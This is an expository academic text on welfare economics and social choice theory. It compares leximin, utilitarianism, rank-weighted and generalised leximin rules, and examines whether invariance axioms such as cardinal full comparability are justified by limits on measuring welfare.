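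There are many such rules. D’Aspremont and Gevers state a theorem covering all the continuous ones that satisfy weak Pareto and cardinal full comparability. Each rule uses one pair of weights when Ann is worse off and another when Bob is, and the two pairs need not match because the theorem does not assume anonymity. If we add anonymity, the only remaining choice is how much weight to give the lower level. The compromise that many people want is therefore possible for two people but not for three or more.

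### No room for moderate priority

There are two obvious ways to give the worse-off some extra weight without giving them absolute priority. One is to let the weight depend on a person's rank, which violates separability. The other is to let it depend on the person's welfare level, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's welfare. This satisfies separability, because each person's contribution depends only on their own level, but it violates cardinal full comparability, because adding the same amount to every level can change the ranking. For example, the rule prefers (1, 5) to (0, 9), since the square roots add up to about 3.24 in the first case and 3 in the second. If we add 100 to every level, the totals are about 20.30 and 20.44, so the rule prefers (100, 109) to (101, 105).

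Adding 100 matters to this rule because it makes everyone so well off that the worse-off person's extra claim almost vanishes. A prioritarian will say this is right, but under cardinal full comparability the new numbers describe the same situation on another scale. Maskin admits the axiom can be too restrictive, and cites Sen's suggestion that there may be a "distinguished point of utilities below which misery dominates". No rule can give special weight to people below such a point if its ranking must stay the same under every shift of the scale.

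The theorem has an awkward consequence for moderate egalitarians. Suppose we think (4, 5, 5) is better than (1, 5, 9), because a gain of 3 to the worst-off person matters more than a loss of 4 to the best-off. The total is 14 instead of 15, so every weakly utilitarian rule ranks (4, 5, 5) lower. Leximax does too, because the highest level falls from 9 to 5. That leaves only leximin, which also ranks (1.001, 5, 5) above (1, 5, 9). Under these four axioms, then, anyone who accepts one small loss in total welfare for the sake of more equality has to accept every such loss, however large.

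It seems more reasonable to doubt one of the axioms than to take this as an argument for leximin. The judgement that 3 units for the poorest can outweigh 4 for the richest is much easier to accept than the combination of separability and invariance to every common change of scale. Sakamoto takes this approach, giving up full separability so that weights can depend on rank.

### What singles out leximin

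Ordinal level comparability rules out the weakly utilitarian rules, because stretching part of the utility scale can reverse the order of two sums. Minimal equity then rules out leximax, which gives the 1977 characterisation of leximin.

A less drastic invariance axiom has the same effect. Suppose we can tell who is better off than whom and which of two welfare differences is larger, but not how many times larger. The corresponding axiom, which the economist Walter Bossert introduced in 1991, requires the ranking to stay the same under every change of scale that preserves the order of all levels and of all differences between them. One such change turns the levels 1, 2 and 4 into 1, 2 and 5, where the upper gap is still the larger one. No function of the form a + bu makes this change, because it would keep the upper gap twice as large as the lower one instead of making it three times as large.

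D'Aspremont and Gevers adapt an argument by Bossert to show that utilitarianism violates this axiom. They compare (4, 4, 4) first with (1, 2, 8.5) and then with a vector whose top level is slightly higher, such as (1, 2, 9.5).

| Comparison | Sums | Utilitarianism prefers | Leximin prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) and (1, 2, 8.5) | 12 and 11.5 | (4, 4, 4) | (4, 4, 4) |
| (4, 4, 4) and (1, 2, 9.5) | 12 and 12.5 | (1, 2, 9.5) | (4, 4, 4) |

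The differences between the levels 1, 2, 4 and 8.5 are, from smallest to largest, 1, 2, 3, 4.5, 6.5 and 7.5. When 8.5 becomes 9.5, they become 1, 2, 3, 5.5, 7.5 and 8.5, so their order doesn't change. The axiom therefore requires the same ranking in both rows, which no weakly utilitarian rule gives. We can extend the example to larger societies by adding people who have 4 in every vector.

The example needs three people because, with only one gain and one loss, a utilitarian would just need to know which was larger. In the move from (1, 2, 8.5) to (4, 4, 4), one person gains 3, another gains 2 and the third loses 4.5. A utilitarian has to compare the loss with the sum of the gains, but the order of these numbers shows only that the loss is larger than either gain.

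This route to leximin depends on looking at only two vectors at a time. Suppose we also know that people in other states have levels of 6 and 9. The gap from 4 to 6 equals the gap from 2 to 4, and the gap from 6 to 9 equals the gap from 1 to 4, so the gap from 4 to 9 equals the two gains combined. Since 8.5 is below 9 and 9.5 is above it, we can now tell the two rows apart without measuring anything new. D’Aspremont and Gevers report a general result of this kind by the economist Kaushik Basu. If the available levels are dense in some interval, the order of differences also fixes their ratios, and the axiom is no stronger than cardinal full comparability.

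Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ranking of two vectors can depend only on the numbers in them, so it cannot use the levels 6 and 9. Independence therefore does as much to exclude utilitarianism as any real difficulty in measuring welfare does.

### What singles out utilitarianism

Adding continuity to the axioms of Deschamps and Gevers leaves only plain utilitarianism. Leximin and leximax are not continuous. A weakly utilitarian rule that breaks ties between equal sums is not continuous either, because even a tiny loss to everyone in the preferred vector would reverse the ranking.

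Maskin reached this result independently of the joint theorem, in a paper first submitted in 1975. His proof uses a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, by which strong Pareto, continuity and separability imply that the ranking follows a sum g₁(u₁) + … + gₙ(uₙ), where each gᵢ is continuous and increasing. Anonymity makes all these functions the same function g. This g could still be a square root, so the rule could be prioritarian. Cardinal full comparability then forces g to be a straight line.

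We can choose the units of g so that g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and let m be the level at which g(m) = 1/2. For two people, (m, m) is then as good as (0, 1). By cardinal full comparability, for any two levels a and b, the level a fraction m of the way up from b to a has a value halfway between g(b) and g(a). Maskin applies this result five times.

1. Between 0 and 1, the level is m and its value is 1/2.
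2. Between m and 1, the level is 2m − m² and its value is 3/4.
3. Between 0 and 2 − m, the level is again 2m − m², with a value of 3/4. This must be half of g(2 − m), so g(2 − m) = 3/2.
4. Between 1 and 2 − m, the level is 1 + m − m² and its value is 5/4.
5. Between 2m − m² and 1 + m − m², the level is 3m − 2m², and its value is halfway between 3/4 and 5/4, which is 1.

But g(1) is also 1, and g is increasing, so 3m − 2m² = 1. The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and m is below 1, so m = 1/2. The value of g at any midpoint is therefore the average of its values at the two ends. Repeated halving shows that g lies on a straight line at every quarter, eighth, sixteenth and so on, and by continuity it also does so at every point in between.

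Maskin's m is the same quantity as the threshold α in Sakamoto's proof. Without continuity, α can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Continuity rules out 0. If α were 0, (c, c) would be better than (0, 1) for every positive c, so by continuity (0, 0) would be at least as good as (0, 1), which contradicts strong Pareto. A similar argument rules out 1.

In Maskin's comparison, leximin and utilitarianism share every axiom, including the invariance axiom, except Hammond equity, which only leximin satisfies, and continuity, which only utilitarianism satisfies. D'Aspremont was disturbed that invariance axioms alone could account for the difference between the two rules. Maskin's result shows that the rules can instead differ on the moral question of whether a tiny gain to the worse-off may outweigh any loss to the better-off.

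However, continuity alone gives little support to utilitarianism. The rule with rank weights 4, 2 and 1 is also continuous and satisfies every other axiom in Maskin's theorem except separability. Someone who rejects leximin because it reacts sharply to small changes still needs a reason to prefer the unweighted sum to a weighted one.

### Equality as a tie-breaker

Requiring that at least one Pigou–Dalton transfer be strictly better is not enough to select leximin from the three kinds of rule. Sakamoto proposes this mild preference for equality as an axiom and mistakenly states that leximin is then the only rule left. Utilitarianism with ties broken by leximin also satisfies the axiom, because a Pigou–Dalton transfer leaves the sum unchanged and leximin then favours the transfer. The variance rule satisfies it as well.

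Much stronger transfer axioms do not rule out this utilitarian alternative either. Kamaga (2018), in *When do utilitarianism and egalitarianism agree on evaluation?*, used two axioms to set out to describe the judgements that utilitarianism and leximin share. One requires every Pigou–Dalton transfer to be a strict improvement. The other concerns combinations of an equalising transfer with one that increases inequality, where nobody's rank changes. When Kamaga added separability and cardinal full comparability, only two rules remained: leximin, and utilitarianism with ties broken by leximin. With a weaker Pigou–Dalton axiom, which allows a transfer to make no difference, plain utilitarianism remained too.

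The axiom on combined transfers is needed to exclude the variance rule, which already counts every Pigou–Dalton transfer as an improvement. In the move from (0, 4, 10, 10) to (1, 3, 5, 15), the second person gives 1 to the first and the third gives 5 to the fourth. Leximin ranks the new distribution higher because the lowest level rises. Utilitarianism with ties broken by leximin does too, since the total stays at 24. The variance rule ranks it lower, because the wider gap at the top raises the variance more than the narrower gap at the bottom reduces it.

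The two rules that satisfy Kamaga's axioms have very little in common when total utilities differ. Utilitarianism with ties broken by leximin ranks (1, 1, 1000) above (334, 334, 333.9) because the first total is larger by 0.1.

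## Which further rules appear when separability holds only between ranks?

Rank weights of 4, 2 and 1 violate separability because an unaffected person can overtake somebody who gains or loses, which changes the weight on that gain or loss. A weaker condition requires that the ranking not depend on unaffected people only while they keep their place in the order from worst-off to best-off. This condition allows many compromises between leximin and utilitarianism, including the moderate priority for the worse-off that the theorem of Deschamps and Gevers rules out.

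### Keeping one's place in the order

Under *rank-separability*, if two sorted vectors have the same welfare at certain ranks, we can change those shared levels in the same way in both without affecting which vector is better, as long as both stay sorted.

Suppose again that Ann rises from 0 to 1, Carol falls from 10 to 7, and Bob's level stays the same.

| Bob's level | Sorted vector before | Sorted vector after | Rank with a shared level |
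|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0, 5, 10) | (1, 5, 7) | second |
| 8 | (0, 8, 10) | (1, 7, 8) | none |
| 20 | (0, 10, 20) | (1, 7, 20) | third |

Rank-separability requires one verdict on the change for all of Bob's levels between 1 and 7, and one for all levels of 10 or above, but the two verdicts may differ. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, the change counts as an improvement when Bob has 5 but not when he has 20. This weighted rule satisfies rank-separability because a level that has the same rank in both distributions adds the same amount to both scores.

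Separability and anonymity imply rank-separability. Anonymity lets us sort both vectors, so if they have the same level at some rank, the same person holds that level in both, and separability applies. The converse fails because rank-weighted rules can satisfy rank-separability without satisfying separability.

Sakamoto's 2024 version of rank-separability also implies anonymity. It covers pairs of vectors that are identical once sorted, such as (9, 2, 5) and (2, 5, 9), and requires the rule to rank all such pairs the same way. A vector paired with itself is one such pair and must be a tie, so the others must be ties too. D'Aspremont and Gevers state the axiom only for sorted vectors, so they must assume anonymity separately.

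### Rank-weighted utilitarianism

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, proposed the rule now known as *rank-weighted utilitarianism*. It gives each rank a fixed positive weight, no larger than the weight of the rank below, and a vector is better if its weighted sum is larger.

With weights of 5, 3 and 1 for three people, dividing the score by 9 gives average welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. For (1, 5, 9), the average is 5 and the Gini coefficient is about 0.36, which gives about 3.2. With these weights, (4, 5, 5) is better than (1, 5, 9) but (1.001, 5, 5) is worse. No rule in the previous section could combine these two judgements.

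| Weights | Score of (1, 5, 9) | Score of (4, 5, 5) | Score of (1.001, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (utilitarianism) | 15 | 14 | 11.001 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 29 | 40 | 25.005 |
| 10,000, 10, 1 | 10,059 | 40,055 | 10,065 |

The last row ranks these three vectors as leximin does.

Ebert (1988), in *Rawls and Bentham reconciled*, showed that the rules that use a weighted sum of ranked welfare are the only orderings that satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, rank-separability, continuity and cardinal full comparability. The theorem allows any positive weights, including ones that favour the best-off or put almost all the weight on the median. Ebert therefore describes the family as a bridge between utilitarianism and rank dictatorship.

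The Pigou–Dalton principle requires the weights to follow Weymark's order. Moving one unit from the second rank to the first changes the score by the first weight minus the second, so the transfer does not lower the score only if the first weight is at least as large as the second. Balasubramanian (2014), in *On weighted utilitarianism and an application*, finds this principle contrived because it requires a planner who may not be a utilitarian to pay special attention to changes that keep the total constant.

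Balasubramanian also gives a short proof of Ebert's theorem. Rank-separability works like ordinary separability among sorted vectors, so Debreu's theorem yields a sum g₁(u[1]) + … + gₙ(u[n]) with a continuous increasing function for each rank. Changes of scale of the form a + bu keep a sorted vector sorted. Balasubramanian uses them much as Maskin did to show that each function's value at any level is the average of its values at two levels, one above and one below, that are equally far from it and as close to it as we like.

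A continuous function with this property must be a straight line. Suppose it rose above the line joining two points on its graph, and take the last place between them where its height above that line is greatest. That height would have to be the average of the heights above the line at two nearby places, one on each side. But the height to the right is lower and the height to the left is no greater, so their average is too small. By the same argument, the function cannot fall below the line.

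None of these axioms determines how fast the weights should fall. Sakamoto thinks the choice reflects how much inequality a society will tolerate, so it calls for political agreement and perhaps experiments on how people react to inequality. In 2020 Bossert and Kamaga tried to narrow the choice by adding an axiom that leaves only mixtures of the lowest level and the average. For instance, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 amount to 60 per cent of the lowest level plus 40 per cent of the average. Sakamoto objects that their axiom requires society to widen gaps among the well-off in order to narrow gaps lower down, which many other rules avoid.

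### Generalised leximin

Without continuity, some ranks can have absolute priority over others. Sakamoto's *generalised leximin* divides the ranks into consecutive blocks and scores each block by a weighted sum, again with weights that never increase towards the top. It compares the scores of the lowest block first and moves up to the next block only if they are tied.

Take four people, with the worst-off rank as one block and the other three ranks as a second block with equal weights.

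| Vectors compared | Lowest block | Sum of the second block | Generalised leximin prefers | Leximin prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 6, 10) and (1, 5, 5, 5) | 1 and 1 | 18 and 15 | (1, 2, 6, 10) | (1, 5, 5, 5) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 100, 100, 100) | 2 and 1 | 6 and 300 | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |

If the weights in the second block were 3, 2 and 1 instead, (1, 2, 6, 10) would score 28 and (1, 5, 5, 5) would score 30, so the rule would agree with leximin on the first pair.

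Leximin treats every rank as its own block. At the other extreme, a single block containing all the ranks gives rank-weighted utilitarianism, possibly with a rule for breaking ties. A government could also use fifths of the population as blocks and compare the average welfare of the poorest fifth first, which would let it weigh gains and losses against each other within that fifth. But a tiny rise in the poorest fifth's average would still justify any loss to everyone else, so Harsanyi's objection to the difference principle applies to every rule with more than one block.

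Sakamoto proves that every ordering satisfying strong Pareto, rank-separability, the Pigou–Dalton principle and cardinal full comparability is generalised leximin. The proof uses the threshold α from the previous section, here applied to the levels of two adjacent ranks. Equalising the two levels is an improvement when the common level is more than a fraction α of the way from the lower level to the higher.

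1. Equalising at the halfway point is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, so α is at most 1/2.
2. As before, α is the same for all pairs of levels at these two ranks. Rank-separability is enough to restore everybody else's level after a change of scale.
3. One unit at the lower rank is therefore worth (1 − α)/α units at the upper rank, or has absolute priority if α is 0.
4. Each adjacent pair of ranks can have its own α. Suppose that among four ranks α is 0 between the first and second, 1/3 between the second and third, and 1/4 between the third and fourth. The zero separates the worst-off rank from the rest. The other two fractions give exchange rates of 2 and 3, so the upper block has weights 6, 3 and 1.

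Compounding the rates does not cause the contradiction it caused under full separability, because the third rank always lies between the second and the fourth. The rate between the second and fourth ranks is therefore 2 times 3, or 6.

In the 2020 working paper, Sakamoto stated the theorem as an "if and only if", with anonymity as a separate axiom. The published version rightly makes only the one-way claim, because the definition of generalised leximin allows any method of breaking ties within a block, and some methods violate the axioms. For example, a rule that puts equal weights on the two lowest ranks and breaks ties in favour of the second rank would place (1, 3, 9) above (2, 2, 9), contrary to the Pigou–Dalton principle.

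The published definition is also slightly too narrow, because it requires a rule to complete all comparisons within one block, including tie-breaks, before comparing the next. A rule for three people that compares the sum of the two lowest levels, then the highest level, then the lowest satisfies all four axioms. But it ranks (2, 2, 5) above (1, 3, 5), and (1, 3, 5) above (2, 2, 4). No fixed ranking of (2, 2) and (1, 3) within the lowest block can produce both results. The theorem is correct if we take it to determine the ranking of two sorted vectors only when their weighted sums differ in the lowest block where the vectors differ.

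If we drop the Pigou–Dalton principle, the blocks no longer have to be consecutive or start from the bottom. Sakamoto's example for five people compares total welfare at the second and fifth ranks, then at the first and fourth, then at the third. Sakamoto sees no ethical value in such a rule.

### How further axioms shrink the family

| Axiom added to Sakamoto's four | What remains |
|---|---|
| Continuity | rank-weighted utilitarianism |
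| Perfect equity | rules whose lowest block is the worst-off rank alone |
| Full separability | leximin and some weakly utilitarian rules |
| Hammond equity | leximin |
| Ordinal level comparability | leximin |

Continuity excludes every rule with more than one block for the same reason it excludes leximin: when two vectors tie in the lowest block, the slightest gain there can reverse their ranking. Continuity also requires the rule to rank vectors with equal weighted sums as equally good.

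Perfect equity, the preference for complete equality when neither state is better for everyone, requires the worst-off rank to be a block of its own but lets the ranks above it form blocks of any size. If the lowest block contained two or more ranks, a large enough gain at the second rank could make up for a loss at the first. For instance, with weights of 2 and 1 on the two lowest ranks, (1, 10, 10) scores 12 in that block and (2, 2, 2) scores only 6.

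Hammond equity makes every α equal to 0, so each rank becomes its own block. In the 2020 paper, Sakamoto characterises leximin by Hammond equity, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and cardinal full comparability. The last two axioms are redundant by Hammond's theorem.

Ordinal level comparability has the same effect, because it turns the mild Pigou–Dalton principle into Hammond equity. For example, an increasing function can turn the move from (1, 9) to (1.1, 2) into a transfer of one unit, from (1, 4) to (2, 3). The transfer is no worse under the Pigou–Dalton principle, so the original move must be no worse either. The argument works for any change that Hammond equity covers, whatever the welfare levels of the people it doesn't affect. The compromises between leximin and utilitarianism are therefore possible only if the sizes of gains and losses are meaningful.

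### Does separability deserve its place?

D'Aspremont and Gevers defend separability by arguing that it saves us from deciding exactly who belongs to society, as long as we include everyone with something at stake. They compare it with independence of irrelevant alternatives, which saves us from listing every possible state. Under weights of 4, 2 and 1, Ann could also fairly complain that Bob's becoming rich should not weaken her claim against Carol.

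Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, calls the choice between leximin and utilitarianism "repugnant" and recommends giving up separability to avoid it. Sakamoto considers separability the least legitimate of the standard axioms because it leaves no room for concern about relative position.

Balasubramanian, however, calls rank-separability "rather bizarre and unsatisfying" and doubts that it makes much moral sense without full separability. The usual reason for ignoring unaffected people is that they have nothing at stake, but different people can hold the same rank in two vectors. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol go from (1, 5, 9) to (5, 2, 7). The second rank has 5 in both vectors, but Bob holds it in the first and Ann in the second, and everybody's welfare has changed. Rank-separability lets us replace that 5 with a 6 in both vectors without changing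 how they compare, and the usual reason cannot justify this because nobody is unaffected.

We could reply that anonymity makes (5, 2, 7) exactly as good as (2, 5, 7), in which Bob is unaffected. But if we ignore Bob's level because he has nothing at stake, we should also ignore it when he overtakes Carol, and that leads back to full separability. Concern for relative position does not support rank-separability either, because the axiom requires the same verdict on Ann and Carol whether Bob has 20 or 20 million, although they are much further behind him in the second case.

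Giving up rank-separability as well leaves very little structure. Sakamoto observes that the weights on the ranks could then vary from one vector to another, and that we would need a new axiom to choose among the possibilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe one large family of rules, a result they call "an embarrassment of riches". These rules satisfy weak Pareto, continuity, cardinal full comparability and *convexity*, the condition that moving part of the way towards a state that is at least as good never makes things worse. Each rule has a fixed set of possible weightings of the individuals, and scores a vector by the lowest weighted average that any of these weightings gives. If the set contains only equal weights, the rule is utilitarianism, and if it contains every possible weighting, the rule is maximin.

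The case against separability also depends on keeping cardinal full comparability. Prioritarian rules such as the sum of square roots satisfy separability but violate that axiom. Which axiom to reject depends on why the worse-off should have priority. Rank weights depend on who is worse off than others and, as Sakamoto acknowledges, not on how badly off anyone is in absolute terms. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, a unit for the worst-off person counts five times as much as a unit for the best-off, whether the three people's welfare levels are (1, 5, 9) or (1001, 1005, 1009).

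## Do limits on measuring welfare justify the invariance axioms?

Under cardinal full comparability, a rule's ranking of social states cannot depend on how badly off people are in absolute terms. Two of the derivations of leximin depend on this axiom or on the stricter ordinal level comparability. Economists usually defend these axioms on grounds of measurement rather than morality, arguing that welfare has no natural scale, so the ranking must not depend on the scale we choose. That argument is hard to deny, but the axioms require more than independence from the choice of scale.

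### The argument from measurement

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, sets out the argument while reviewing Matthew Adler's *Measuring Social Welfare*, an introduction to the field.

1. No scale of welfare is special. We can state a mass in grams or kilograms, and in the same way several lists of numbers can represent the same facts about how well off people are.
2. Suppose only certain comparisons have meaning, such as who is better off than whom. Then any change of scale that preserves those comparisons gives another list that represents the same facts.
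3. The ranking of social states should depend on the facts, not on which list we use. It makes no sense to be willing to run a distance in miles but not the same distance in kilometres.
4. So if we apply such a change of scale to two vectors, their ranking must stay the same.

There is a separate dispute about which welfare comparisons we can make. For example, *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) asks what could give meaning to adding up different people's welfare, and considers operations such as living one whole life after another. The main objection to the argument is to the move from step 3 to step 4, and it applies whichever comparisons are possible.

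### A new scale or a real change?

The sum of square roots ranks (1, 9) and (4, 4) as equally good, since 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. But if we add 7 to every number, it ranks (8, 16) above (11, 11), by about 6.83 to 6.63.

But the added 7 can mean two things. We may have only moved the zero of the scale, as when we convert Celsius to kelvins. The people at 8 and 16 are then exactly as well off as when we called their levels 1 and 9, so the tie should remain. Or the scale may be the same and everybody is better off by 7 units, which gives a prioritarian a reason to change the ranking. Step 3 covers only the first case, but cardinal full comparability covers both because it applies to the numbers, which are the same in both cases.

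Sen had noticed the problem by 1977. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, quote his remark that invariance to doubling everyone's welfare numbers is reasonable if we have halved the unit, but "quite a restriction" if everyone really has more welfare. They argue that the problem arises because a table of welfare numbers leaves out what the numbers mean. For example, 1 stands for the best possible life on a scale from 0 to 1 but the worst on a scale from 1 to 3.

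Sakamoto's 2021 paper makes the same point with incomes. If a dollar is worth 100 yen, we should rank ($1, $5, $10) against ($2, $3, $5) the same way as (¥100, ¥500, ¥1,000) against (¥200, ¥300, ¥500), because the money is the same. But cardinal full comparability also requires the same ranking for ($11 million, $15 million, $20 million) against ($12 million, $13 million, $15 million). Someone who wants to protect the poorest person in the first pair might not care much about protecting the poorest multimillionaire in the last.

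### Where the two cases become one

The confusion arises from independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions that reduce social choice to a ranking of vectors. Morreau and Weymark show this with a rule that has a minimum acceptable level of welfare. The rule compares sums of welfare if everybody reaches the minimum in both states, and applies maximin otherwise.

| Situation | State x | State y | Minimum | Better state |
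|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | x |
| Everyone's welfare halves | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | y |
| Welfare still halved, but in units half the size | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | y |

The last two rows describe the same facts, so they should have the same verdict, and they do. But the first and last rows contain the same numbers and have different verdicts. Independence requires the ranking of two states to depend only on their numbers, so the rule violates independence, although the rule responds sensibly to the facts. Morreau and Weymark conclude that independence and the Pareto conditions should apply only when we measure welfare on the same scale throughout.

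### Naming the scale

If we always state the scale, we have one ranking of vectors for each scale, and invariance only determines how to translate between them. On the original scale, the square-root rule adds up √u. On a scale where every level is 7 higher, it adds up √(u − 7), so (8, 16) and (11, 11) both score 4, just as (1, 9) and (4, 4) do on the original scale. If everyone really gains 7 units, we stay on the original scale and use √u, which ranks (8, 16) higher.

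Morreau and Weymark point out that we may then choose any ranking on one scale that satisfies the other axioms, and invariance determines the ranking on every other scale. In this form, invariance no longer excludes any rule. Sakamoto notes that the mathematics is the same as if welfare had a single correct scale. But we need not believe that it has one, just as we need not think dollars are more correct than yen.

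Sakamoto uses this approach to widen the family of rank-weighted rules. In Ebert's theorem, each rank has its own increasing function, and cardinal full comparability forces them all to be straight lines. Without that restriction they can curve, so a rule can respond both to a person's rank and to how badly off that person is. For example, suppose a rule takes the square root of each welfare level before applying weights of 5, 3 and 1. At (1, 5, 9), a small gain to the worst-off person then counts 15 times as much as an equal gain to the best-off. At (1001, 1005, 1009), it counts only about five times as much. The Pigou–Dalton principle still requires the function for a lower rank to be at least as steep as the function for a higher rank at any higher level of welfare.

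Nebel (2021) objects that Morreau and Weymark need a different rule for each scale, and proposes to keep a single rule by including units. A person's welfare would be 5 "utils" rather than 5, just as a mass is 5 kilograms. Any constant in the rule must then be an amount of welfare too. The square-root rule, for instance, adds up the square roots of people's distances above a reference level. Moving the zero of the scale shifts the numbers for the reference level and everyone's welfare equally, so the distances stay the same. If everyone's welfare really rises, the reference level stays where it was and the distances grow.

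Nebel compares this with the growth of trees. Suppose Ann and Bob each plant two trees that start at 1 metre and double in height every year. Ann cuts one down after a year and the other after two, so their average height when cut is 3 metres. Bob cuts both down after 21 months, when they are about 3.4 metres tall. Bob's average is higher, but if every tree had grown for 12 times as long, Ann's would be. The law of growth contains a fixed period, the doubling time, which we can call one year or 12 months, so this reversal does not show that time has a natural unit.

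### Would a richer scale be enough?

We might keep the standard argument but assume that we can measure more about welfare. If it made sense to say that one person is twice as well off as another, the only permitted changes of scale would be multiplications by a positive number. The square-root rule gives the same ranking after any such change. For example, multiplying every welfare level by 4 doubles every score, so the order of the scores stays the same.

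But the square-root rule does not work for negative levels, which we need if some lives are not worth living. Nebel shows that no prioritarian rule can pass the test if levels may be positive or negative. Here a prioritarian rule is one that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and continuity, and counts every Pigou–Dalton transfer as a strict improvement. By continuity, (1, −w, 0, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0) for some positive w.

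1. Double everything. By invariance, (2, −2w, 0, 0) is also exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
2. Transfer 1 unit from the first person to the third, and w units from the fourth to the second. Both transfers reduce a gap, so the result, (1, −w, 1, −w), is strictly better than (0, 0, 0, 0).
3. By separability and anonymity, replacing two people's levels of 0 and 0 with 1 and −w never makes a difference. Doing it for both pairs makes (1, −w, 1, −w) exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which contradicts step 2.

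If we drop this invariance condition, a prioritarian can rank distributions by the sum of −e^(−u/λ) across people, where u is a person's welfare level and λ is a fixed amount of welfare. This rule, called the *Kolm–Pollak rule*, gives more weight to gains at lower levels and works for both positive and negative levels.

### Comparing only levels without accepting leximin

These rules all use the sizes of gains and losses, so they do not help if we can compare only levels. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) gives a rule for that case too. The rule fixes one level of welfare and prefers the state in which more people are above it. If the same number of people are above it in both states, the rule applies leximin.

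Suppose the fixed level is 5. The rule prefers (2, 3) to (1, 4), because nobody is above 5 in either vector and leximin decides. But it prefers (1, 6) to (4, 4.5), because one person is above 5 in the first vector and nobody is in the second. An increasing function can turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 4, 4.5 and 6, so these verdicts violate ordinal level comparability. The rule still satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, and it is neither leximin nor leximax.

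Yet applying it requires knowing only who is better off than whom and who is above the fixed level. Nebel compares this with the Mohs scale, which shows which of two minerals is harder but not by how much. A collector can decide to keep only rocks above a certain level on that scale without measuring hardness more finely.

A critic may reply that the fixed level is extra information about welfare. Nebel answers that the level comes from the moral rule, not from the structure of welfare. This seems right, although it leaves open how we would choose the level. The rule is also not very attractive, because following it would mean making a thousand people miserable to lift one more person just above the level. But it shows that a limit on what we can compare does not, by itself, lead to leximin or leximax.

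### Other defences of invariance

Nebel considers several ways to support a general principle that implies all the invariance axioms. The principle requires the ranking to stay the same under any change in people's welfare that preserves every relation in the structure of welfare, even if the change is real.

One defence of the invariance axioms is that without them, the correct ranking of states might be unknowable. If we can find out how well off people are only by comparing them with each other, we could never tell whether everyone was 7 units better off than we thought. Nebel accepts that the ranking might be unknowable, but points out that axioms such as strong Pareto would still rank many pairs of states. Our judgements about which states are better might also be evidence of how well off people are.

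A bolder defence is that only the relations between welfare levels are real. Some philosophers hold this view about mass, and conclude that it is impossible for everything to have twice its actual mass. On the same view of welfare, a gain of 7 for everybody in every state would be no change, and the standard argument would work again. Nebel replies that we know a universal doubling of mass would be undetectable only because we know the laws of physics, whereas the moral law that links welfare to the ranking is what is in dispute. The defence is also hard to believe, because a world in which everyone is in agony seems different from one in which everyone is slightly bored, even if the gaps between people are the same.

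Nebel gives more weight to simplicity. A rule with a special level or a constant such as λ is less simple than leximin or utilitarianism, which need neither. If we can compare only welfare levels, and only within one person's life, it would be absurd to pick arbitrary numbers for each person and add them up. A single threshold complicates a rule much less, and Nebel thinks a good enough moral reason could justify it.

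Finally, invariance might be a moral requirement. Nebel credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with observing that someone can accept an invariance axiom without accepting the matching view of measurement. They could think that we can compare gains and losses perfectly well but that they should not count. This position is coherent, but it needs a moral argument, and it is not obvious that morality requires invariance even to simple proportional changes. Nebel recalls Kolm's example of the French strikes of May 1968, which ended with the same percentage rise for everyone. Labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 more and executives on 800 got 100 more. The radicals felt cheated because the gap had grown, though others would say that inequality had not changed.

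Ordinal level comparability is much less plausible as a moral requirement than as a claim about scales. If (600, 700) and (1.001, 1.002) are two real outcomes rather than two descriptions of one outcome, anyone who thinks the size of a loss can matter will want to judge the move from (1, 1000) to each of them separately.

### Ignorance is not a reason for leximin

d’Aspremont and Gevers describe an invariance axiom as a statement of how finely a planner can discriminate between tables of welfare. On this reading, ordinal level comparability describes a planner who knows the order of people's levels and nothing more. The two economists doubted that levels are any cheaper to compare than gains.

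Even if levels were easier to compare, ignorance of a loss's size would not justify treating that size as irrelevant. A planner who knows only the order of the levels could decline to rank (1, 4) and (2, 3). One quasi-ordering that leaves them unranked places a vector above another only if it is at least as high at every rank and higher at some rank. It satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and ordinal level comparability. The planner must choose between leximin and leximax only because the 1977 theorem also requires a complete ranking.

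### What happens to the theorems

All the theorems remain mathematically true, but if invariance applies only to changes of scale, the other axioms no longer exclude the rules in the last column.

| Theorem | Invariance axiom | A rule that satisfies the other axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Gevers: one rank dictates | ordinal level comparability | headcount above a fixed level, then leximin |
| d'Aspremont and Gevers: leximin | ordinal level comparability | headcount above a fixed level, then leximin |
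| Deschamps and Gevers: leximin, leximax or weak utilitarianism | cardinal full comparability | Kolm–Pollak rule |
| Maskin: utilitarianism | cardinal full comparability | Kolm–Pollak rule |
| Ebert: weighted sums of ranked welfare | cardinal full comparability | Kolm–Pollak rule with rank weights |
| Sakamoto: generalised leximin | cardinal full comparability | Kolm–Pollak rule with falling rank weights |

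Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* identifies a further problem with the 1977 characterisation of utilitarianism. The characterisation assumes that we can compare people's gains but not their levels. If so, it makes no sense to say that Ann and Bob swap levels, and anonymity has no content. Nebel replaces anonymity with an axiom about swapping gains and losses. Suppose Ann gains 3 and Bob loses 3. Undoing this change gives Ann a loss of 3 and Bob a gain of 3, which is the same change with the names exchanged. The axiom requires the same verdict on the change and its reversal, so the states before and after must be equally good. Together with strong Pareto, the new axiom implies utilitarianism without any invariance axiom, but it is already so close to utilitarianism that it offers little independent support.

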